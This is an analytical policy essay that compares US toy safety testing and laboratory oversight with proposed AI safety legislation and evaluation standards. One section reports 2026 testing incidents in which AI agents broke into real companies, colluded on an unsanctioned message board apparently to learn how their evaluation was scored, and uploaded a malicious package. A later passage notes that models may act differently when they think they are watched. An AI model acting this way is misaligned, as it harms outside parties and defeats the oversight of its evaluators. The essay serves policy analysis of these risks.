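The bills are far from becoming law. SAFE is only a discussion draft, and its sponsors released their outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

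### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

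Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

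Other testers had similar problems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

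These incidents complicate the case for mandatory testing. Unlike a drop test on a toy, a test of hacking ability can hurt people outside the laboratory. A law that required more such tests would create more chances for them to go wrong, so it would also need rules on how testers contain a model. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent harm during testing.

Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies and testers involved, and the law might not have required them to disclose it. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* draws a similar distinction between the state laws and an earlier federal draft. The four Anthropic incidents caused no known injuries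 and, by the company's account, involved no concealment, so they probably fell outside the definition. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report near misses. A toy importer, by contrast, must tell the CPSC about a toy that exceeds the lead limit even if no child has been hurt.

Legal action followed in the fall. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic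 and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. This could give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that misleads customers about its safeguards may be liable. But the FTC can't enforce a promise that a company never made, and both cases concern companies' past conduct, so they won't determine which tests the next model has to pass.

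### How 2026 compares with 2007

The toy recalls led to a law partly because the failures were visible, there were companies to hold responsible, the industry had come to support a mandate, and Congress could adopt a standard that was already written.

AI now has visible failures, but they have done less harm so far. The break-ins are not known to have injured anyone, whereas children had died after swallowing magnets and lead jewelry. But Washington started to react to AI before anything comparable had happened. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and described its hacking abilities. A poll for Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

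The companies responsible are also easy to identify, since several disclosed the incidents themselves. But they are politically harder to regulate than the toy makers were. Mattel could blame subcontractors in China, and stricter testing would mainly affect imported goods. AI rules would apply to leading American companies that Trump sees as competing with China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot", he said on the day of the accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

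Industry support for regulation is partial. The September accord leaves open the possibility of writing its steps into law later, and OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023, according to CSIS. But a company can support regulation in general while seeking a weak version of it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and could even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

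As with toys, one attraction of a federal law is a single set of rules. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with Republican Jay Obernolte, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Without the override, the bill is probably more acceptable to safety advocates, but companies have less reason to want it.

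The biggest difference between toys and AI is that AI lacks a standard. In 2008, Congress could turn an existing toy standard into law in one section of the Act. The EU's code of practice is perhaps the closest equivalent for AI, but it mainly describes how companies should assess risk and sets few pass marks. Under the White House accord, each company will have its own internal standards.

The politics are also less favorable. The 2008 Act had nearly unanimous support in the House and a president willing to sign it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) found little consensus on AI and reported that Trump opposed regulation. There is some agreement across parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol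 Hill*). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Whether to wait for a larger failure

The main argument for acting now is that some AI failures could not be undone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it puts more weight on prompt response and containment. Toy recalls are imperfect, but a parent can at least throw away a painted train, whereas a developer cannot take back a downloaded model or undo an attack carried out with its help.

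Delay in passing a law also adds to the time the law takes to work, which was several years for toy testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that wait the bill's biggest problem. If Congress acted only after a major failure, the public would wait for the bill to pass and then for most of its requirements to start.

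The argument against an early mandate is that lawmakers may choose the wrong tests and find them hard to change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, warned that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He was speaking in support of the original FRONTIER Act, so he was objecting to fixed rules rather than to legislation. The lead limits that made the CPSC refuse an exclusion for tire valves are an example of such rules.

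AI policy already tends to focus on the latest scare. Trump's June order came two months after the Mythos announcement, and it uses a benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the government should examine. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

A bad early law could also block better ones. Bullock called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The current proposals avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

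The objection that a law would freeze tests in place is strong against a statute that lists specific tests, but much weaker against these three bills, which leave the evaluation system to a regulator that could update it. On balance, this favors acting before a larger failure, provided that the regulator has enough staff and money. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the release gate it examined would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. The CPSC was short of staff and money when it had to implement the 2008 Act. An AI regulator with the same shortages would have to delay releases or approve models it had not properly examined.

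## The written standard a product is tested against

Section 106 of the 2008 Act made ASTM F963 binding by naming it, without writing out its requirements, as the text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 2056b* shows. Anyone can read the standard free in ASTM's online reading room, but the CPSC warns that firms may have to buy some of the other ASTM standards that F963 refers to.

### How the toy standard changes

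Section 106 also covers revisions to the standard; otherwise, the 2008 rules would still apply. ASTM must notify the CPSC when it revises the standard, and the agency has 90 days to object, only on the ground that the revision does not improve safety. If it objects, the old version stays in force. If it does nothing, the new version becomes law 180 days after ASTM's notice.

The latest revision followed this schedule, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). ASTM gave notice on October 23, 2023. The CPSC asked for public comments, received two, voted 4–0 to accept the revision and published its decision three days before the deadline. F963-23 became mandatory on April 20, 2024. One change to the battery safety rules requires laboratories to drop, pull and twist toys with small batteries even if the toys are for children over eight. Earlier versions exempted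 those toys.

| Version | Mandatory for toys made after |
|---|---|
| F963-07 | February 10, 2009 |
| F963-08 | August 16, 2009 |
| F963-11 | June 12, 2012 |
| F963-16 | April 30, 2017 |
| F963-17 | February 28, 2018 |
| F963-23 | April 20, 2024 |

The CPSC can also accept only part of a revision. In 2017 it refused a clause that would have exempted push and pull toys from a noise limit. The clause had been added without ASTM's usual ballot. The rest of F963-17 became law. This power to refuse is a useful check because the committee includes representatives of the companies that the standard regulates.

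But the deadlines start only when ASTM acts, and six years passed between the last two mandatory versions. If ASTM is too slow or too lenient, the CPSC can write its own stricter rule, and under section 106 it must aim for the highest feasible level of safety. The agency then has to develop the rule itself, with a proposal, public comments and a final vote.

### What makes a toy test enforceable

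The federal ban on small parts leaves a tester very little to decide. The test cylinder is 1.25 inches wide and up to 2.25 inches deep, roughly the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three. Under eCFR's *Size requirements and test procedure*, the tester puts the toy in the cylinder without compressing it, and the toy fails if it fits entirely inside in any orientation. If it doesn't fit, the tester puts it through use-and-abuse tests and then tries each detached piece in the cylinder, except for paper, fabric, yarn, fuzz, elastic and string. The regulation even makes the inch measurements binding and gives the metric ones only for convenience.

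Chemical limits are similarly definite. The figures below for lead and phthalates come from *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Hazard | What the laboratory checks | The toy fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small parts (toys for under-threes) | The toy and any piece that comes off it | Anything fits entirely inside the cylinder |
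| Lead in paint | Lead as a share of the weight of the dried paint | It exceeds 90 parts per million |
| Lead elsewhere | Total lead in each part a child can reach | It exceeds 100 parts per million |
| Listed phthalates | Soft plastic parts a child can reach | Any exceeds 1,000 parts per million |
| Magnets | Strength of any loose magnet that fits inside the cylinder | Its flux index, a measure of magnetic pull, is 50 or more |

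A laboratory may have to decide which category applies, for example whether a decoration on a cup is paint, with a limit of 90, or part of the cup, with a limit of 100. CPSC's *Staff Responses to Commissioners' Questions* (2011) suggests trying to lift the decoration off with a razor blade. If it comes off, it is paint, but a decoration that has fused with the glass in a kiln counts as part of the glass.

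Some limits are more directly connected to harm than others. The noise limit for push and pull toys in F963-23 comes directly from research on hearing. US workplace guidance recommends at most 85 decibels over eight hours and allows 3 decibels more each time the exposure time halves. For an assumed 1.5 hours of play, that gives about 92.3 decibels at the child's ear. A small standing toddler's ear is about 63.5 cm from the toy's wheels, but the laboratory's microphone is only 50 cm away, where the sound is louder by 20 × log₁₀(63.5/50), or about 2.1 decibels. Adding this gives 94.4 decibels, which ASTM rounded to 94.

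Congress chose the limit of 100 parts per million for lead without deriving it in this way, and told the CPSC to apply it unless it was not technologically feasible. The Act treats a limit as feasible if, for example, products that meet it are already on sale. CPSC staff collected test results from industry and others, including more than 13,000 tests of metal toy parts, and found that over 99% of the results they relied on met the limit. They did not claim that the data represented the whole market. Staff counted the limit as feasible even if the available low-lead materials cost more. In a January 2011 memo, attached to Chao and Kim's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2011), they acknowledged that they had no health data on small changes at such low levels of lead.

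The limit therefore reflects what manufacturers can achieve, and a toy with 110 parts per million is not known to be more dangerous than one with 90. This is still a reasonable way to set a limit for lead, because even small amounts can harm children and there is no obvious safe level. It also gives the laboratory the number it needs to test against, whether or not that number marks a natural boundary.

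### Results close to the limit

Test results can vary even when the limit is precise. YKK, a zipper maker, sent samples containing about 71 parts per million of lead to 20 laboratories, and only half returned results within 10% of that figure. Another company told the CPSC it had seen differences of 30% within a single laboratory. The companies reported these figures themselves while arguing against a lower limit, but CPSC staff also accepted that results varied.

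Measurement errors matter most near the limit. A laboratory would have to overstate the lead in YKK's sample by about 40% to fail it, but an overstatement of just over 5% could fail a part with 95 parts per million. Nord (2012), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, cited a survey in which almost 70% of the jewelry and accessory firms that responded had seen products fail by 5% or less. Nord was a critic of the rules and the survey came from a trade association, so the result probably does not describe a typical children's product.

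CPSC staff proposed a safe harbor that would have protected manufacturers from some of these failures, and thought it unlikely to harm anyone's health. The commission rejected it. Manufacturers can protect themselves, at some cost but with no loss to children, by keeping lead well below the limit. A tolerance above 100 parts per million would only have led to the same argument about a higher number.

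### How the standard fell out of date

The Act requires the CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and lower them if feasible. GAO found in January 2026 that the agency had never done these reviews, which were due in 2014, 2019 and 2024 for the paint limit and in 2016 and 2021 for the general limit. The CPSC had also skipped the required reviews of its method for measuring lead in paint. Officials blamed a lack of resources, and the agency agreed to carry out the reviews.

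Without a review, the limit on lead in children's products stayed at 100 parts per million by default. It is hard to say whether children were worse off as a result, but there was reason to consider a lower limit. One comment the CPSC received in 2010 cited tests of 669 children's products in which only 7% had more than 40 parts per million, the level recommended by the American Academy of Pediatrics. A review might still have found that some materials could not meet that level.

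The problem was less serious for phthalates. The CPSC made the interim ban permanent in 2018 after an expert panel examined the evidence, and officials told GAO they knew of no major scientific change since then. But they had no written procedure for checking, so GAO could not tell how reliably they would notice one.

Water beads are a clearer case of harm that the standard missed. They are made of absorbent plastic and swell in water, some from 2 mm to 16 mm across and others from 7 mm to 50 mm. If a child swallows one, it can grow in the intestine and cause a blockage. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025) estimates that US emergency departments treated 6,300 injuries related to water beads from 2017 through 2022.

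F963 had included a test for expanding toys since its 2016 version. The laboratory soaked the bead for up to 72 hours and then pushed it with a rod toward a hole 20 mm wide. If the bead went through, it passed. CPSC staff found two serious mistakes in this test:

- **The hole was too big.** ASTM had based it on the valve at the bottom of an 18-month-old's stomach, where its experts expected a blockage. But beads usually leave the stomach before they have finished growing, and often get stuck further on, at the valve between the small and large intestines.
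- **The rod broke the beads.** A bead that fell to pieces under the rod could go through the hole and pass, whereas beads that children had swallowed stayed whole.

A laboratory could follow this procedure perfectly and still approve a dangerous toy. Accreditation and honest reporting would not have prevented this, because the test method was flawed.

The CPSC also had difficulty finding a better number, because it could not find reliable measurements of the second valve in young children. It used accident records instead. An ASTM draft proposed a 12 mm hole, based on a 13-month-old girl whose intestine had been blocked by a bead thought to be as small as 13 mm. CPSC staff replied that this showed 13 mm was dangerous, but not that 12 mm was safe. The agency first proposed 9 mm, because a three-year-old had passed about 1,200 beads of a kind that grew to at least 9.32 mm. The Toy Association,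 which represents manufacturers, objected that 9 mm was simply the size of the smallest beads in that product. Another commenter argued that a 9 mm bead could still lodge in a child's nose or ear. The final rule uses 5 mm.

The rule also limits acrylamide, a toxic chemical, to 325 micrograms from 100 small beads or one large one, according to CPSC's *Water Bead Toys Business Guidance*. F963 had no acrylamide test for water beads. The rule took effect on March 12, 2026, 18 months after the CPSC proposed it and more than 13 years after the agency's first action against a water bead toy. It covers only toys, so it does not apply to the same beads sold for flower vases.

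Besides the gap for water beads, F963-23 had no specific performance requirements for neck floats, which hold a baby's head above water, and the CPSC wrote a separate rule for them, according to CPSC's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards*. These gaps existed even though toys change slowly compared with AI models and people have been making toy standards for decades. AI tests are newer, and the models they measure change every few months.

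### Which AI tests could work like toy tests

To work like a toy test, an AI evaluation would need a method that different testers could repeat, a threshold set in advance, and good evidence that models crossing the threshold are more dangerous. Few current evaluations have all three.

| Evaluation | Threshold | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks | None of its own, but results bear on OpenAI's "Critical" rating | Close, because the task is a cyberattack |
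| Anthropic's assessment of help with biological weapons | Described in words, and Anthropic judges whether the model has crossed it | Indirect, because nobody can test it by making a weapon |
| Anthropic's simulated influence campaign | A range of scores chosen by Anthropic | Uncertain, because the targets were simulated people |
| METR's hardest software tasks | None | Indirect, through what the model could do for AI research |
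| ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test | None | None established |

The institute's cyber ranges come closest. These are simulated networks that a model tries to take over, and it either succeeds or does not. The institute built its hardest range, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. In December 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so the range can distinguish models that can do this from those that cannot.

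The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. But the range had no active defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do to an undefended network, and a company with a good security team might stop them. A regulator could still reasonably use this kind of test if it described those conditions as carefully as the small-parts rule describes the cylinder.

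The main thing missing from the AI standard is a legal consequence. A toy that fits inside the cylinder is illegal to sell for children under three, but when a model takes over Zero Energy, it meets a description in OpenAI's own policy, and that policy determines what happens next. GPT-6 Astra had already been available for more than two months when the institute published its report.

An AI model's biological weapons risk is harder to test for. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed a threshold described only in words, and another evaluator could look at the same evidence and disagree. The CPSC had similar trouble setting a size limit for water beads, but it had thousands of injuries to learn from. A regulator cannot wait for several biological attacks before setting a threshold, so it would have to rely on indirect tests and expert judgment for longer.

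### Tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That rise took about eight months, less than half the time the CPSC took to finish its water bead rule after proposing it.

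A test for ranking models is useless once they all score near 100%, but a test for a dangerous ability can still be useful, because a perfect score clearly shows that a model has the ability. Zero Energy, for example, was still useful on the day a model first beat it. High scores are harder to interpret when a test is only a rough substitute for the danger. Models now score too high on Anthropic's influence-campaign test for the company to use it to show that a model is safe, and a regulator should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

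The November result also depended heavily on how the testers ran the model. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% instead of 70.3%. This is a much bigger problem than a 10% disagreement over lead in a zipper. A manufacturer can leave a margin below the lead limit, but a regulator does not know in advance how much a better setup would raise the score. A low score on a dangerous task may only mean the tester used the model badly. The rod that broke the water beads led to the same kind of error, a pass caused by the test procedure, not the product.

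Evaluation awareness can also distort a result in either direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, and so look safer than it is. Or it might act more recklessly because it thinks its environment isn't real, as the Claude models may have done in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Reading a model's written reasoning can help testers spot this, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

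If a toy maker designs a toy to pass the published small-parts rule, the toy becomes safer. But if an AI developer trains a model on the questions in a published safety test, the model may learn those answers and remain dangerous in slightly different situations. The case for keeping some tests secret is therefore stronger for AI than for toys, provided that someone independent of both the developer and the government office running the test can check that it measures what it should.

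### Requiring particular tests or a testing process

A law could name the tests that every frontier developer must run and the results that would stop a release. This would make models comparable, prevent companies from choosing easy tests and let a court determine whether a company had complied. But the tests would become outdated quickly. If a law passed in March 2026 had required ARC-AGI-3, the test would have provided a very different kind of evidence by November. Companies might also concentrate on the named tests and neglect others.

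The alternative is to require a good process, in which developers identify the risks, choose up-to-date tests and explain their decisions. The EU's code of practice mostly works this way. Such a requirement can keep up with new models, but it is hard for a developer to fail. If the developer chooses both the test and the threshold, a regulator has to argue that those choices were unreasonable, which is much slower than measuring a piece of plastic.

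In toy law, the Act makes testing compulsory and F963 supplies the tests, which can change without another vote in Congress. The same arrangement would suit AI better than either a fixed list or a process alone. A statute would define the dangers and what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and a regulator would maintain the tests and thresholds for each danger. Developers would still have to look for risks that the official tests missed.

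The record of the 2008 Act suggests how to keep such a list current. ASTM's revisions to the toy standard became law unless the CPSC objected, and the standard has changed five times. The lead limits could change only if the CPSC began a review, and it never did. ASTM's committee also had staff time and expertise to contribute, so the default rule does not explain the whole difference. But a duty to review the limits every five years was not enough to make the CPSC, which was short of money, begin a review.

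For AI, each official test could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it. If a model scored too high on a test for the result to rule out a danger, the law could presume the model had crossed the threshold until the developer produced a harder test showing otherwise. This would sometimes delay a harmless model or impose safeguards it did not need, and Anthropic's influence test might be such a case. But the developer has the best access to the model and the most to gain from releasing it, so it makes sense for the developer to pay for the harder test.

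Even the 180 days that toy law allows for a revision could be too long for AI. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. A harder test adopted in April with 180 days' notice would have become binding in October, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. An AI regulator would need the power to introduce urgent tests within weeks, and experts who could write them that fast.

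## Who is allowed to test, and how they are kept independent

The CPSC leaves most toy testing to outside laboratories, so it has to decide whose results to trust. By September 15, 2025, it had accepted 702 laboratories, according to GAO. Most were independent, but some belonged to governments or to companies that make children's products.

| Type | Number | What puts a laboratory in this group | Extra review of a first application |
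|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 606 | No government owns or controls it, and neither does any maker of the products it tests | None |
| Government-owned | 59 | A government holds at least 1% of it, funds it directly or can influence its results, among other criteria | A committee, then the CPSC's lawyers |
| Firewalled | 37 | A company whose products it tests holds at least 10% of it or can hire and fire its staff, among other criteria | Analysis of past violations, a committee, then a vote by the commissioners |

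The CPSC's regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?*, set the ownership limits and count indirect stakes toward them. If a toy maker owns half of a holding company that owns 30% of a laboratory, the toy maker's stake in the laboratory is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The laboratory would need firewalled status to certify the toy maker's toys.

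### How the CPSC approves a laboratory

A laboratory first needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory can carry out particular test methods competently. It also checks that managers and staff are free from commercial and financial pressure that could affect their work, according to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*. It reassesses the laboratory at least every five years. The accreditation body must belong to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), a network whose members recognize each other's accreditations.

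The laboratory then applies to the CPSC. It declares who owns it and submits its accreditation certificate and a list of the tests the accreditation covers. The CPSC accepts it only for those tests, so a laboratory accepted only for lead paint must apply again before it can certify magnets. The laboratory must use any test method the CPSC has specified, and it can subcontract work only to another laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for the same test.

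Two CPSC reviewers independently check each laboratory's application. GAO examined a nonrepresentative sample of 34 applications and found that reviewers had looked up each applicant on its accreditation body's website to confirm that the accreditation covered every test requested. Laboratories must renew their acceptance every two years, and two reviewers also check each renewal.

The CPSC mainly checks documents. It can enter and inspect a laboratory during an investigation, but it relies on the accreditation body to judge whether the staff know how to test a toy. Officials told GAO that running their own accreditation program would have taken significant staff and money. The existing network also let the CPSC approve laboratories quickly. The CPSC says it had recognized nearly 250 by the time it accepted a group of four firewalled laboratories in 2010.

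### Laboratories with a conflict of interest

A firewalled laboratory has to show that its owner cannot influence its results. It submits its written policies, training materials, signed records of annual staff training, organization charts with names, and a list of any employees who report to someone outside the laboratory. Staff must be able to report pressure to the CPSC confidentially. The commissioners can accept the laboratory only if they find that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one.

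Large manufacturers can therefore test their own toys. Mattel, the company behind the largest recall of 2007, had an accepted laboratory in Foshan, China, until the site closed in July 2024, according to the CPSC's list of removed laboratories. Staff at a manufacturer's laboratory know the product well and do not have to win customers by being lenient. But they still depend on the manufacturer for their jobs, and the CPSC's committee reviews the safeguards only on the first application, not at renewal. The final vote has also become a weaker check, because the CPSC was down to one commissioner in August 2025 and still had only one when GAO reported in January 2026.

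With government laboratories, the concern is that a government might favor its own laboratory or use it to control exports. Before accepting one, the CPSC must determine that manufacturers in that country can, as far as practicable, choose a laboratory the government does not own, and that other authorities give the government laboratory's results no extra weight. The laboratory's senior managers must also sign a memo that tells staff to reject undue influence, and must display the memo prominently in the local working language.

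Independent laboratories don't go through this extra review, but they also have a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer or importer chooses and pays them. A laboratory that fails too many toys may lose business to a more lenient competitor, and ownership rules don't prevent that.

### Laboratories that lost their approval

The best-known failures were at independent laboratories. GAO reports that in 2022 the CPSC investigated two of these laboratories and withdrew its approval of them. The CPSC's list dates the first withdrawals to December 13, 2023, and the final decisions to spring 2024.

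One of them, Bay Area Compliance Laboratories in Dongguan, had fraudulently used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years. That period would have included several of the renewals the CPSC requires every two years. The other, Shenzhen LCS Compliance Testing Laboratory, had issued false test reports, and a Chinese government body had penalized it for them in June 2021. The CPSC called both withdrawals permanent, but the laboratories may reapply if they meet additional requirements.

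These were still the only two names on the agency's list of laboratories it had acted against in May 2024 (CPSC (2024)), almost 16 years after the 2008 Act. In January 2026 the agency withdrew its approval of four more Chinese laboratories, for the reasons given by the CPSC (2026):

- Shenzhen GTT had falsified test reports and moved its facilities without telling the CPSC.
- Dongguan True Safety had broken testing rules and hidden the suspension of its accreditation.
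- Fujian Berton had also broken testing rules, and had hidden the loss of its accreditation.
- Shenzhen HUAK had certified furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests. The CPSC also found systemic failures in how it tested infant walkers, bath seats and bassinets.

Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, blamed the agency's reliance on what laboratories say about themselves, which he had criticized since 2022. The agency also argued that accreditation in China lacks independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers. But several of these laboratories had already been caught. A Chinese authority had penalized Shenzhen LCS more than two years before the CPSC withdrew its approval, and True Safety and Berton had already had their accreditation suspended or revoked. The CPSC had relied on the laboratories to report these actions themselves, although a dishonest laboratory has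 reason to hide them.

The CPSC sometimes hears directly from accreditation bodies. In April 2026, it immediately withdrew its approval of Zhejiang RTS Test after the Chinese accreditation service suspended that laboratory for cause. In another case, the CPSC learned that a laboratory in Dongguan was no longer accredited only after Amazon emailed the agency and an official asked the Chinese service. The official list has also had simple errors. One laboratory stayed on it for about 18 months after closing in spring 2024.

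GAO found that this dependence on outsiders was typical. From 2014 through August 2025, the CPSC opened 21 investigations of laboratories, fewer than two a year. It opened 19 of them because of information from outside parties rather than its own analysis. But a false report that satisfies both the manufacturer and the laboratory may give nobody a reason to complain to the CPSC.

The CPSC already had a way to look for suspicious patterns. Its 2018 study found that products tested by certain laboratories violated the rules more often than products tested by others. Yet the agency analyzed past violations only for firewalled laboratories, which make up about 5% of those it accepts, and not for independent laboratories, which included Bay Area Compliance and Shenzhen LCS. Officials cited limited resources, and the CPSC agreed to GAO's recommendation to extend the analysis to every type of laboratory.

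Electronic filing of certificates should make this easier, because each certificate names a laboratory, and the CPSC can compare the laboratory's results with what port inspectors find. A high violation rate would give the CPSC a reason to retest some of the products a laboratory had passed, but it would not prove misconduct, since some laboratories test riskier products.

### What happens when the tester no longer depends on the company

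The strongest evidence on conflicts of interest when companies pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Industrial plants had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hired and paid.

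Gujarat's rules already included many of the safeguards that the CPSC relies on. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, required them to have relevant degrees and could decertify a firm for false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the required measurements.

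The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group of 240, plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning. The median repeat visit came ten days after the audit.
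- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of control plants, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported 7% of control plants above the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

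The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the program. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues show that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why those plants responded most.

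Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of this system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the regulator began requiring auditors to be assigned at random, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee.

The experiment shows that certification, professional qualifications and the threat of losing a license can all fail when the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. It does not show how often toy laboratories lie. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a false reading is hard to disprove later, but anyone can buy a toy and measure the lead in its paint again. Retailers and port inspectors also check some toys, which gives laboratories a reason to be careful.

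Random assignment would be hard to run for toys because there are so many manufacturers and hundreds of laboratories, each accepted for different tests. Random retesting would be much simpler. The CPSC could buy a sample of the toys each laboratory had passed, test them again and publish the error rates. But the researchers tested their changes as a single package, so they could not say how much the repeat checks achieved on their own. They expected repeat checks to be a weak incentive without random assignment, because lenient auditors would still attract customers. Publishing error rates might partly solve this for toys, since a retailer could refuse certificates from an unreliable laboratory.

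### When the European Union accepts a toy maker's own word

Under Article 19 of the EU's Toy Safety Directive (2009), a manufacturer can certify a toy without an outside laboratory if it has fully followed harmonized standards (European standards written at the request of the European Commission) that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it must submit the toy to a notified body, an outside organization that a national government has designated to examine products.

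The shape sorter from Guangzhou would probably qualify for self-certification in Europe because its hazards are well known, though an unusual toy might not. The American rule does almost the opposite, requiring outside testing where the CPSC has a safety rule and has said how laboratories can qualify to test for it. In principle, a rule like Europe's would have sent magnetic toys to an outside body before any standard covered magnets, but only if someone had recognized the danger.

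The two rules address different concerns. Congress had just seen companies sell toys with illegal paint, so it wanted an outsider to check whether toys met existing rules. The European directive lets the manufacturer apply a clear standard itself, but requires an outsider's judgment when there isn't one.

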